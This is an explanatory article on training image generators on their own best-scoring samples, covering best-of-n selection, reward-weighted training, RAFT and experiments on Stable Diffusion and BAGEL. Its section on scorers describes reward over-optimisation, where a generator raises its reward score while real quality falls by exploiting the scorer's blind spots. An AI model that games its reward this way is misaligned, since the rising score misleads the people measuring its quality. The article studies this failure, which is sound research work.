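# Fine-tuning image generators on their own best-scoring samples

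## How an image generator is trained on its own best samples

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models that began in 2022, is the best-known example. Running such a model ten times on one prompt produces ten different pictures, some much better than others. One way to improve the model is to generate several images per prompt, pick the best with an automatic scorer, train the model further on those picks, and repeat the process with the trained model. Researchers have tried many versions of this loop since 2023. They disagree about how much of the benefit of picking the best images carries over to the trained model, how many repetitions help, and whether the scorer's errors accumulate in the pictures.

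### From noise to image

Training starts from images with captions. The training program mixes each image with random noise:

noisy image = a × clean image + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

The noise is a fresh set of Gaussian random numbers, one for every value in the image. The noise level b runs from almost 0 (a nearly clean image) to almost 1 (nearly pure noise). A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the denoising loss, which is the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise, averaged over images, noise levels and noise draws. In *Diffusion Models*, Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025) derive this loss as a simplified form of a bound on the probability that the model assigns to its training images.

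To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 mix image and noise along a straight line and predict the difference between the two. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) explains that, after rescaling, their noisy images match those of a diffusion model. Results for one kind of model therefore usually apply to the other.

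The denoising loss trains the network to produce images like those in the training set, including their flaws. It has no term for beauty or for fidelity to the prompt. Fine-tuning on the model's own best-scoring samples therefore keeps the same loss and changes the training set, so that the model learns to produce images more like those samples.

A few settings matter in every experiment. The random seed is the number from which the computer generates the starting noise. Some sampling methods also inject new noise at each step, and then those draws shape the picture too. Seeds have habits of their own: *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found some that consistently give greyscale images, borders or large skies. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), runs the network with and without the prompt at every step and exaggerates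 the difference:

estimate = without prompt + λ × (with prompt − without prompt)

A larger λ improves quality but reduces variety. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

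### The scorers and their blind spots

People are too slow and too expensive to rate every image the loop generates, so a reward model does it instead. This is a program that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number used in place of a human rating. Four reward models are especially common.

CLIP score measures whether an image and its prompt are about the same things. CLIP is a network that maps images and texts to vectors in one shared space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's. The score handles grammar poorly. For example, CLIP tends to confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*). On Winoground, a test that requires matching two captions to two images, CLIP score got everything right in 7.8% of cases, compared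 with 16.7% for random guessing.

Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as a replacement. The score is the probability that a model that answers questions about images will say "Yes" to "Does this figure show ...?" Their best version reached 46.0% on the same test, compared with 85.5% for people. VQAScore does not measure aesthetics, so an ugly picture of the right scene can score very well.

The LAION aesthetic predictor has the opposite gap, because it never receives the prompt. It is a small network that takes CLIP's image vector as input, and the founder of the non-profit LAION trained it to predict how people rate a picture from 1 to 10. About 60% of the training images came from a photography contest website. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used it to score a large collection of paintings. None of the 4,968 abstract works reached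 6, while 208 of the 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, a painter of city scenes, scored above 6.5.

ImageReward, a model meant to steer training, predicts which of two images for a prompt people would prefer. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built it by training BLIP, an image-and-text network, on 136,892 human comparisons. On test comparisons it chose the same image as the human 65.1% of the time, against 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor and 54.8% for CLIP score. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a similar rate, 65.3%, on a separate set.

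ImageReward has a known weakness in how it scores people's appearance. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took images of people generated from prompts that did not mention race and adjusted the starting noise to raise their ImageReward scores. Afterwards, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) objects that earlier audits failed to separate a preference for one group from a penalty for altering a picture in any way. This is a reasonable objection to comparisons of edited photographs, but it does less to explain why optimisation changed faces so consistently in one direction.

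Several scorers are poor at detecting malformed objects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing structural errors such as duplicated limbs. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. Training can amplify such weaknesses. When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator by reinforcement learning on HPS, a preference model of the same general kind as ImageReward, the HPS score rose while measures of composition and consistency with the prompt fell. This pattern, in which the trained reward rises while independent measures of quality fall, is called reward over-optimisation. A careful experiment therefore also reports a held-out measure, which is a score,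 human rating or prompt set not used to choose the training images.

### The loop

In each round, the generator makes n images for each prompt in a list, using different seeds (papers also write K or M for n), and the reward model scores them. The simplest method, best-of-n, keeps only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. The generator then trains on the kept images and their prompts with the ordinary denoising loss, and the next round uses the trained generator to make new images.

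Variants differ mostly in which images they keep and how they weight them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives equal weight to every image that scores above a threshold or ranks high enough. Reward-weighted training uses all the images and weights each in proportion to a function of its reward. A variant can also use a guided search instead of drawing images independently. Particle search, for example, copies promising partly denoised candidates and drops the others.

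Picking the best-scoring image from several samples works without any training. In Xu and colleagues' tests with 9, 25 or 64 images per prompt, annotators preferred ImageReward's picks to random ones in 77.1% of comparisons on average. But a user who wants the best of 64 has to generate 64 images every time. Training the generator takes extra compute once, and each later image takes the same compute as before.

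The pattern comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. A slow tree search, the expert, finds strong moves, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate them. The network then guides the next search, which finds stronger moves. They wrote that progress depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. In their imitation test, the network played about as well as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The rules of Hex determine who won, but a reward model that scores images can be wrong about which one is best.

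Selecting samples by score does not require reward gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would change the score. Methods that use these gradients pass them back through the reward model and the denoising steps into the generator's weights, so the reward must be differentiable from end to end. With selection, the score only determines which images enter the training set, so it could also be a count of objects or a person's yes-or-no judgment.

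The loop also doesn't need to compute the likelihood of an image. With a language model, the probability of a whole sentence can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its words, and reinforcement learning uses that number to make good sentences more likely. Xu and colleagues point out that a latent diffusion model like Stable Diffusion yields no such number for a finished picture. Some reinforcement-learning methods use the probability of each denoising step instead. The loop lowers the denoising loss on a chosen image, which raises a bound on the image's likelihood.

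Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, note that post-training can lose information when it turns reward feedback into data. With best-of-n, for example, the training set records which image scored highest, but not by how much or what was wrong with the others.

Training a model on its best-scoring samples also moves it away from where it began. KL divergence measures how far. It is the average, over images from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each image is under the new model than under the old. If the models are identical, it is zero. Suppose the old model drew a street by day half the time and by night half the time, and the new one, otherwise the same, always draws day. Every image the new model makes is twice as likely as before, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The model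 has lost half its variety even though the divergence looks small, so a low KL divergence does not guarantee diverse pictures. Many methods aim for high reward minus a multiple of this divergence, which discourages the model from drifting far. The plain loop has no such term, so only the amount of training limits the drift.

### How much of the gain stays

Call the mean reward of single images from the original model the starting mean, that of the selected images the searched mean, and that of single images from the trained model, with no selection, the trained mean. Then

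retained share = (trained mean − starting mean) ÷ (searched mean − starting mean)

The retained share is the gain from training divided by the gain from search. Suppose, as an invented example, that before training, single images average 0.20 and best-of-8 images average 0.80, and that after training, single images average 0.50. Search gained 0.60 and training gained 0.30, so the retained share is 50%.

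After a second round, the share can be calculated in two valid ways. Suppose best-of-8 from the new model averages 0.95, and training on those images raises the average for single images to 0.65. Measured against the current round's search, the share is 0.15 ÷ 0.45, or 33%, which describes how efficiently one round of training absorbs its own data. Measured from the original model against the first round's search, it is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%, which describes how far training has replaced the search a user could have run on the original model. This second figure can exceed 100%. If later rounds raise the single-image average to 0.86, single images score higher than the original model's best-of-8.

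The current-round figure can also mislead. When a model's images for a prompt have become nearly alike, best-of-8 might add only 0.04 to the score, so a model that keeps 0.03 of that gain has a share of 75% but has hardly improved. The share also depends on n. If best-of-64 on the original model averages 1.10, the first round's gain of 0.30 is a third of the search gain instead of half, though the trained model is the same.

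The share can also depend on the choice of prompts. The model has already trained on winning images for the training prompts, so part of its improvement on them may be memory. If the starting and searched means on unseen prompts are again 0.20 and 0.80 but the trained mean is 0.38, the trained model achieves 30% of the improvement from search. The figure for unseen prompts is the one that matters to users. All three means must come from the same prompts, reward model and guidance setting.

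### Why luck is hard to keep

A winning image scores well partly because of its seed. Li, Le and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *All Seeds Are Not Equal*. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 480 images with each of five seeds, from prompts that asked for four objects, and counted the objects with a vision-language model. The best seed gave the right number 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. On new kinds of object, the gap widened to 38.3% for the best and 17.5% for the worst. The seed influences the layout, and one that spreads objects over a two-by-two grid leaves room for all four, while one that crowds them into a corner tends to lose some. The seed still matters in newer generators, but *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) observes that bad seeds in models such as Stable Diffusion 3 now produce images that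 look convincing at first glance.

Each user will draw a different seed, so to keep the gain from the search, the trained model has to do from any starting noise what the old model did only from a lucky one. The denoising loss encourages this because the training program discards the seed that produced each winning image and mixes the image with fresh noise each time. At high noise levels, where the layout forms, one noisy image could have come from many clean ones, and the estimate with the lowest squared error is an average over all of them. Features that many winners share, such as a roomy layout, shift that average, while features peculiar to one winner usually have little effect. Some images also win because the reward model scored them incorrectly, and that part of the gain does not reflect better pictures.

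Li and colleagues then tried to make the benefit of good seeds permanent. They ranked 100 seeds by counting accuracy, used the best ones to generate one image for each of 2,400 training prompts, and fine-tuned only the parts of the network that control its attention. On unseen prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 got the count right 37.5% of the time. Sampling from good seeds raised this to 43.0%, and fine-tuning on good-seed images raised it to 48.5%. The gain from fine-tuning was twice the gain from sampling, a retained share of 200%. However, fine-tuning on images from random seeds also raised accuracy, to 41.8%, so some of the improvement came from training on this type of prompt. Subtracting those 4.3 points lowers the share to about 120%. The same calculation for PixArt-α, another diffusion model, gives 100%.

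Best-of-n will probably not work as well as training on images from these good seeds. Each seed was ranked on 60 images for every number of objects, so its advantage was repeatable and had a common cause that the network could learn. The search was also weak, since it kept typical images from good seeds rather than the best of many images. Best-of-n selects individual images, which gives the network a higher score to match, and more of those images score well through luck that will not recur.

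## Reward-weighted training, from Stable Diffusion in 2023 to BAGEL in 2026

Reward-weighted training keeps every generated image and gives the better ones more influence. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a single round. They built about 2,700 prompts by combining 25 objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six and eight backgrounds, as in "Two blue dogs in the forest". The model generated 27,528 images for these prompts, and human labellers marked each one as a good or bad match. They rated 70.4% of the colour images good, but 34.4% of the counting images.

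The reward model is a small network that takes CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues trained it to predict the labels. To make it use the prompt, they also trained it to score the original prompt above altered ones, such as "Green dog" for an image that labellers had accepted as a red dog. On unseen prompts, it picked the image that people preferred about 80% of the time, more often than CLIP score did.

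### The loss

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator to reduce this quantity:

loss = average of [−r × log p(generated image | prompt)] + β × average of [−log p(pre-training image | caption)]

Here p is the probability that the generator assigns to an image, and r is the image's reward. −log p falls as p rises, so reducing it makes the generator more likely to produce the image. In practice, the denoising loss replaces −log p. Multiplying by r weights each image by its reward, so an image with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the weight of one with 0.1, and an image with a reward of 0 has no effect.

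The second average is over 625,000 captioned images from the LAION collection that had passed an aesthetic filter. These images have no reward weight, and β sets how much they count as a group. Lee and colleagues added this term because the generated images covered only a few objects and settings, and a model trained only on those images overfits to them.

The evaluation used the mean reward on 120 test prompts and the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), on captions of everyday photographs. Training on the labelled images alone raised the mean reward from 0.43 to 0.69 but nearly doubled the FID, from 13.97 to 26.59. Adding 16,000 unlabelled images, scored by the reward model, raised the reward to 0.79 and lowered the FID to 21.02. Adding the pre-training term kept the reward at 0.79 and lowered the FID to 16.76, still above its original value.

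### Better alignment, slightly worse pictures

Half of the 120 test prompts used the five objects that Lee and colleagues had kept out of the labelled data: bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf. For each prompt, nine raters compared four images from the fine-tuned model with four from the original. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven raters said the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. At least seven preferred the original's image quality, or fidelity, in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 10%, a difference of about six prompts.

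Lee and colleagues also tested selection without training. They generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and showed raters the four with the highest rewards. Compared with four random images, the selected ones received at least seven votes for alignment in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of fidelity. Compared directly with this selection, the fine-tuned model won 20% of comparisons on alignment and lost 10%, but on fidelity it won 3% and lost 20%.

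Training retained at least 63% of the reward gain from selection. It raised the mean reward by 0.36 from a starting value of 0.43, and selection could have added at most 0.57 because the reward cannot exceed 1. The exact share is unknown because Lee and colleagues don't report the mean reward of the selected images.

The raters' votes suggest the retained share was higher. On prompts with familiar objects, the fine-tuned model's lead over the original (votes for minus votes against, in percentage points) was 49 for colour, 58 for counting and 39 for backgrounds. Selected images from the original model led by 31, 55 and 38. Dividing the fine-tuned model's leads by these gives retained shares of 157%, 105% and 103%. The votes varied widely, so the colour figure in particular is rough, but single images from the fine-tuned model seem to have matched their prompts at least as well as the selected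 images did.

Part of the explanation is that selection kept the best four of 16 images, which is an easier target than the single best. Training can also carry a skill from one prompt to another, which selection cannot do. If none of the 16 images for "Four tigers" shows four tigers, selection cannot supply one, but a model that has learned to draw the right number of dogs may also draw the right number of tigers. The votes are consistent with this. For counts of unseen objects, raters preferred the fine-tuned model's alignment to that of the selected images by 53% to 27%, its largest lead. Its fidelity result was also its worst there, with 52% of votes going against it.

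Some of the gain may have come from training on this type of prompt rather than from the reward, as in Li and colleagues' test with random seeds. Lee and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on the same images at equal weight, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The fine-tuned model also sometimes produced oversaturated colours, duplicated objects or images that were too similar for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the oversaturation came from highly rewarded images in the training set that had the same problem. Their labellers had judged how well images matched their prompts, so a garish green dog was a good match for "A green colored dog", and the weighting made such dogs more common after only one round.

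### From weighting to selection

Using the reward itself as the weight has drawbacks. Many scorers return negative numbers, which would reverse the effect of the loss. The weights also depend on where the scale starts. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 differ by a factor of nine, but if the scorer added 1 to everything, the factor would drop to about 1.7, although the ranking and the gaps would be the same. Exponential weights avoid both problems:

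weight = exp(reward ÷ T)

T is the temperature. The weights are always positive, and adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HIVE*, derived this weight for a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. They looked for the distribution of images that maximises

mean reward − T × KL divergence from the original model

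For each image, they set the derivative of this expression to zero, which gives

log(new probability) = log(old probability) + reward ÷ T − a constant

Taking exponentials of both sides shows that the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward ÷ T). Samples from the old model, weighted by this exponential, can therefore be used in place of samples from the ideal new one. The temperature T sets how strongly moving away from the original model is penalized. A high T makes the weights nearly equal, so the model hardly changes, while a low T gives the best images most of the weight.

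The derivation is exact for the ideal distribution but only approximate for a trained diffusion model. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that the denoising loss is a bound on the log-probability, so weighting it optimises the intended objective only very approximately.

Suppose a model generates four images for one prompt, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The table gives each image's share of the total weight and the mean reward a model would reach if it reproduced the weighted set perfectly.

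| Method | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Weight = reward | 38% | 33% | 21% | 8% | 0.73 |
| Exponential, T = 1 | 33% | 29% | 22% | 16% | 0.67 |
| Exponential, T = 0.3 | 48% | 34% | 13% | 5% | 0.78 |
| Exponential, T = 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 0.87 |
| Exponential, T = 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Filter at 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0.73 |

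At a temperature of 0.01, weighting is effectively best-of-4. At 0.1, it is already stricter than the filter, which treats the images that scored 0.5 and 0.9 the same. Stricter weighting makes the scorer's mistakes more harmful. If the reward of 0.9 is an error, the model at the lowest temperature trains only on the wrongly scored image.

Exponential weights are never negative at any temperature, so training on even a poor image makes the model slightly more likely to generate similar ones, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes.

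HIVE is weak evidence for the method in practice. It applies the reward weights to existing pairs of original and edited pictures, not to fresh samples from the model. Zhang and colleagues also tried turning each reward into a text label, such as "The image quality is five out of five", and asking for the top label when generating. Users liked the two versions about equally, but the label version did slightly better on a separate automatic test, so Zhang and colleagues used it for their main results. There, it received about 25% more votes than the same model without human feedback. They add that feedback does not help when all of the model's outputs are wrong in the same way.

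### Weighting against filtering on BAGEL

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, tested exponential weights on BAGEL, a much newer generator with 14 billion parameters that can produce both text and images. In the mode relevant here, BAGEL writes out its reasoning about the prompt and then generates the image by flow matching.

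Chen and colleagues assembled about 3,500 prompts for things BAGEL gets right only some of the time, such as written words, exact counts, relative positions and upside-down objects. BAGEL generated 100 samples for each, 357,300 in all. The reward was a version of VQAScore. Chen and colleagues converted each reward to a z-score, its distance from the mean of all samples in standard deviations, and weighted each sample by exp(5z). They applied the weights to the loss on the reasoning text, the loss on the image, or both.

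For comparison, they ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the 204,181 samples (57.1%) that scored at least 0.5, all weighted equally. They also trained a model on every sample at equal weight, a control that Lee and colleagues' experiment lacked.

Four benchmarks served as held-out measures. GenEval checks objects, counts, colours and positions. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts, and WISE uses prompts that require general knowledge. OneIG-Bench separately scores several qualities, including how accurately a model renders text and how much its images for the same prompt differ.

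| Model | GenEval | DPG-Bench | WISE | Text | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL before training | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, equal weights | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Filter at 0.5 | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| Weights on text loss | 0.79 | 83.84 | 0.69 | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| Weights on image loss | 0.80 | 83.60 | 0.70 | 0.077 | 0.144 |
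| Weights on both losses | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

The model trained with both losses weighted beat the filtered model in every column, and the filtered model did not improve on the original BAGEL in any. Some of the gaps are not meaningful. When Chen and colleagues ran the original BAGEL on GenEval with 11 different seeds, in its non-reasoning mode, the score ranged from 0.769 to 0.790. Rescoring the same pictures on DPG-Bench changed the result by up to 0.3 points. They treat the weighted model as no better than the original on DPG-Bench and WISE. The clear gains are on GenEval and in text rendering, which improved ninefold from a very low base.

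The original BAGEL's scores, in the first row of the table, are only roughly comparable with the rest, because Chen and colleagues took some from earlier papers and measured others under different settings. The trained models ran with a guidance strength of 10, while BAGEL's standard settings use 4, so some of the fall in diversity may come from the stronger guidance. Among the trained models, which all ran under the same settings, diversity is nearly the same with and without reward weights, so the reward seems to have reduced diversity little further.

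The choice of reward also mattered. Weighting both losses with ImageReward instead of VQAScore gave only 0.80 on GenEval and 0.040 on text rendering.

### Was the filter strict enough?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains come from how training applies the reward, and that filtering on reward alone is not enough. Filtering did little in their equal-weight control, where discarding the lowest-scoring 43% of samples gave almost the same results as keeping them all. But the experiment compares strict weighting with a lenient filter, so it cannot show that filtering itself is the problem.

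Rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so weighting samples by exp(5z) is equivalent to using a temperature of 0.1 or less on the original reward scale. A sample that scored 1.0 therefore counted at least 148 times as much as one that scored 0.5, whereas the filter counted them equally.

The weights had a mean of 73.9, or 28% of the maximum of 262. Samples below the 0.5 mark contributed almost nothing to the total weight, so those above it had an average weight of about 129, about half the maximum. Weighting therefore favored some samples over others that the filter treated as equally good.

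This could explain why text rendering improved most. A poster with one misspelt word might score 0.6. The filter would include it at full weight, while exponential weighting would give it less than a fiftieth of the weight of a poster that scored 1.0. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but training with the filter's threshold set to 0.9 would test it directly.

A single cutoff for all prompts has another weakness. Suppose all 100 images for "A street sign" pass, but only five pass for "A tray of 6 cookies". The filter doesn't favor the better street signs, and the training set has 20 times as many street signs as trays of cookies. In Chen and colleagues' data, every sample passed for 4.7% of the prompts. A cutoff for each prompt, such as its 10 best images, would select within every prompt and represent all prompts equally. However, the exponential weights have the same weakness,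 because Chen and colleagues calculated the z-scores over all prompts together. Even the best tray of cookies would get a tiny weight if it scored 0.6. Not adjusting for each prompt probably made both methods worse, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between them.

Black and colleagues had made a fairer comparison of filtering and weighting in 2023, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They included weighting as a baseline for a policy-gradient method. Their filter kept the top 10% of images for each prompt, and they calculated the exponential weights within each prompt too. Over repeated rounds, the two methods performed about equally well at raising the aesthetic score and at making image files smaller or larger. Black and colleagues preferred the filter because it was simpler and needed fewer resources. The result shows that filtering can perform about as well as weighting when the filter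 is strict and adjusts to each prompt. It may not carry over to counting or spelling, because the rewards had little to do with whether a picture matched its prompt.

The BAGEL runs also differed in ways unrelated to selection. Chen and colleagues did not divide the image loss by the average weight, so that loss was far larger in the weighted runs than in the filtered one. The optimiser compensates when the whole loss is scaled by the same factor, but BAGEL also trains on a text loss, and the balance between the two may have shifted. This cannot explain the best model's whole lead, because the run that weighted only the image loss had the same increase in scale and reached just 0.80 on GenEval and 0.077 on text. The learning rate also took 1,000 steps to reach its full value in the filtered run and 500 in the best weighted run, a small difference in a training run of 5,500 steps.

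The advantage of weighting was much smaller when Chen and colleagues removed the reasoning passages and trained BAGEL to draw directly from the prompt. Equal weights on all samples gave 0.444 on text rendering and 0.78 on GenEval, while exponential weights gave 0.475 and 0.80. Both models rendered text far better than the best model that reasons first. Most of the improvement over the original BAGEL's 0.244 on text rendering came without using the reward, although the difference in settings applies here too. Chen and colleagues did not try the filter in this mode, or a stricter cutoff in either mode. Keeping the top 28% of samples for each prompt would come closer to the strictness of their weights and would show whether the weighting itself adds anything.

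## RAFT: repeated rounds of best-of-K training

Lee and colleagues generated their images once and trained once. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward ranked fine-tuning", repeated the process, with each round training on outputs of the model from the round before. The first version was published in April 2023 and the final one in December. Most of the paper's tests were on language models, with a smaller set on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

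The RAFT paper presents the method as a simpler alternative to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models on human preferences. PPO typically holds three models in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of the original and the reward model. RAFT generates, scores and trains in separate stages, so it can load one model at a time. It also trains on only a small fraction of what it generates, which saves computing time because a training step takes more computation than generating.

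### The algorithm

One round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of b prompts from the training list.
2. Generate K outputs for each prompt with the current model.
3. Score all b × K outputs with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the b kept outputs with its ordinary training loss.

The next round starts from the newly trained model. In the main language experiment, each round used b = 2,048 prompts. With K = 8, the model generated 16,384 answers per round, then trained twice on the best answer to each prompt. A larger K makes selection stricter, but generation takes proportionally longer.

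Language models have one more setting, the sampling temperature. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature makes the likely words even more likely, so the answers become more alike. (The temperature in exponential reward weights is a different quantity.) A high temperature produces more varied answers to choose from, including more bad ones. In the image experiments, variety came from the random seeds, and this setting was not used.

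RAFT can also include a KL penalty, which replaces the reward in step 3 with

adjusted reward = reward − β × log(probability under the current model ÷ probability under the original model)

If the current model is ten times as likely as the original to produce an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 2.3β. Averaged over the current model's answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the original model. An answer with a slightly lower reward can therefore be selected instead if it is more typical of the original model. The penalty is awkward to apply to images because their exact probabilities are not available.

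Without the penalty, the learning rate and the number of rounds are the main limits on how far the model drifts. When Dong and colleagues used RAFT without it to train a model to write positive film reviews, fluency and variety fell sharply once the reward passed a certain level. A smaller learning rate gave more reward for the same loss of fluency. Selection also limits drift somewhat, because it implicitly maximises a reshaped reward minus a KL penalty, as Anil, Haque and colleagues later showed.

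### Why the scale of the reward does not matter

Only the order of the scores decides which output wins. If three images score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the third wins, even if we multiply every score by 100 or square it. Exponential weights are less robust, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. PPO also uses the size of the reward, and in practice it depends on recentring and clipping the scores.

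Ranking within each prompt also keeps easy prompts from crowding out hard ones, because each prompt contributes exactly one winner, however low its scores are. Crowding out can happen under the single cutoff that Chen and colleagues used, and also in the first version of RAFT, which ranked the whole batch together. The final version keeps whole-batch ranking as an option for rewards that are comparable across prompts, since it needs fewer samples.

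To test how well ranking works with a noisy scorer, Dong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards in a run with K = 32. In two further runs, they shifted the average noise up or down for a random fifth of the prompts or a random fifth of the answers. Measured without the noise, RAFT's reward stayed close to that of a noise-free run, while PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward. Random errors sometimes cause ranking to select the second- or third-best answer, but that answer is still much better than average. The test does not cover a scorer that makes the same mistake every time, which would cause ranking to consistently select answers with that mistake.

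### What perfect training would achieve

If training worked perfectly, single images from the new model would match the old model's winners in quality and variety, and the gain from search would determine the gain from any number of rounds.

For one prompt, let F(r) be the probability that a single image scores r or less. The best of n independent images scores r or less only if all n of them do, which has probability

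F(r) × F(r) × ... × F(r) = F(r)^n

After one perfect round, this is the distribution for single images from the new model. The second round takes the best of n from that model, so its winners have the distribution

(F(r)^n)^n = F(r)^(n²)

Each further round raises the distribution to the power n again, so after k rounds it is F(r)^(n^k), the same as for best-of-(n^k) from the original model. Two perfect rounds of best-of-8 equal best-of-64, and three equal best-of-512. *BOND* (2024), a method for language models, uses this identity to approximate best-of-N with a very large N while generating only a few samples per prompt.

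*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) provides a way to picture the size of the gain. If everything the model could produce for a prompt is ranked from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1, generating one image amounts to picking a random position on that scale. Best-of-n takes the highest of n such positions, which is on average n ÷ (n + 1), or 0.89 for best-of-8.

The same method gives the KL divergence. An image at position u is n × u^(n−1) times as likely under best-of-n as under the original model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners, which equals log n − 1 + 1/n.

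The table shows the results of these formulas for perfect rounds of best-of-8. The conversion from positions to rewards assumes that the rewards follow a normal distribution. Gains are in standard deviations of the original model's rewards.

| Rounds | Equivalent search | Average position | Total gain | Gain from this round | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-8 | 0.889 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
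| 2 | Best-of-64 | 0.985 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | Best-of-512 | 0.998 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 | Best-of-4,096 | 0.9998 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 |

The third round adds half as much reward as the first, even when the model learns the selected images perfectly, because selection reduces the variation in rewards. After one such round, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.6 of its original value, so the best of eight new images stands out less from the rest. Every round after the first still adds about 2 to the KL divergence, so each additional unit of reward comes with a larger increase in divergence.

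How quickly the gains shrink depends on the distribution of rewards. For example, a reward might be 1 if an image shows the right number of objects and 0 otherwise. If the model succeeds on a prompt 40% of the time, at least one of eight images will be right in 98% of cases. A round of training that matched this best-of-eight success rate perfectly would leave almost no room for improvement in a second round. If the rewards instead have a long upper tail, as in an exponential distribution, each round adds about as much as the one before, though this can't continue for long when the reward has a fixed maximum.

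Real training usually learns only part of the gain from each round's search, which leaves more for later rounds. It can also exceed the ideal by transferring a skill from one prompt to another, which perfect imitation of each prompt's winners cannot do.

### Repairing small images in Stable Diffusion 1.5

The main image experiment tried to fix Stable Diffusion 1.5's poor results at 256 by 256 pixels. Stable Diffusion's early training used images of that size, but later training on larger ones made it worse at generating them. Version 1.5 works well at 512 by 512. Improving the smaller images would help people with modest computers, because generating one takes about 20% of the usual time, according to *An alternative of PPO towards alignment*, a forum post that introduced RAFT.

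Dong and colleagues used as prompts the ten class names from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The reward was the score from a LAION aesthetic predictor. They kept one image in 20, so in a round over all ten prompts they generated 200 images and kept ten. They then trained a LoRA addition for 100 steps before generating again.

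The trained model's small images reached an aesthetic score of 6.55, and Dong and colleagues describe the improvement in quality as significant. They saw a similar improvement on prompts the model had not trained on, the class names of the larger CIFAR-100 collection, so it is unlikely that the model had just memorised ten good pictures.

However, this fault was unusually easy to train away, because it affected every prompt in the same way and the model had once been able to generate images at this size. Winning images for "frog" and "truck" would both tend to have a coherent small-scale layout, which training can easily retain. A prompt for four tigers on a red sofa needs a more specific improvement. The unseen prompts were also bare class names, so they tested transfer to new objects but not to new kinds of request.

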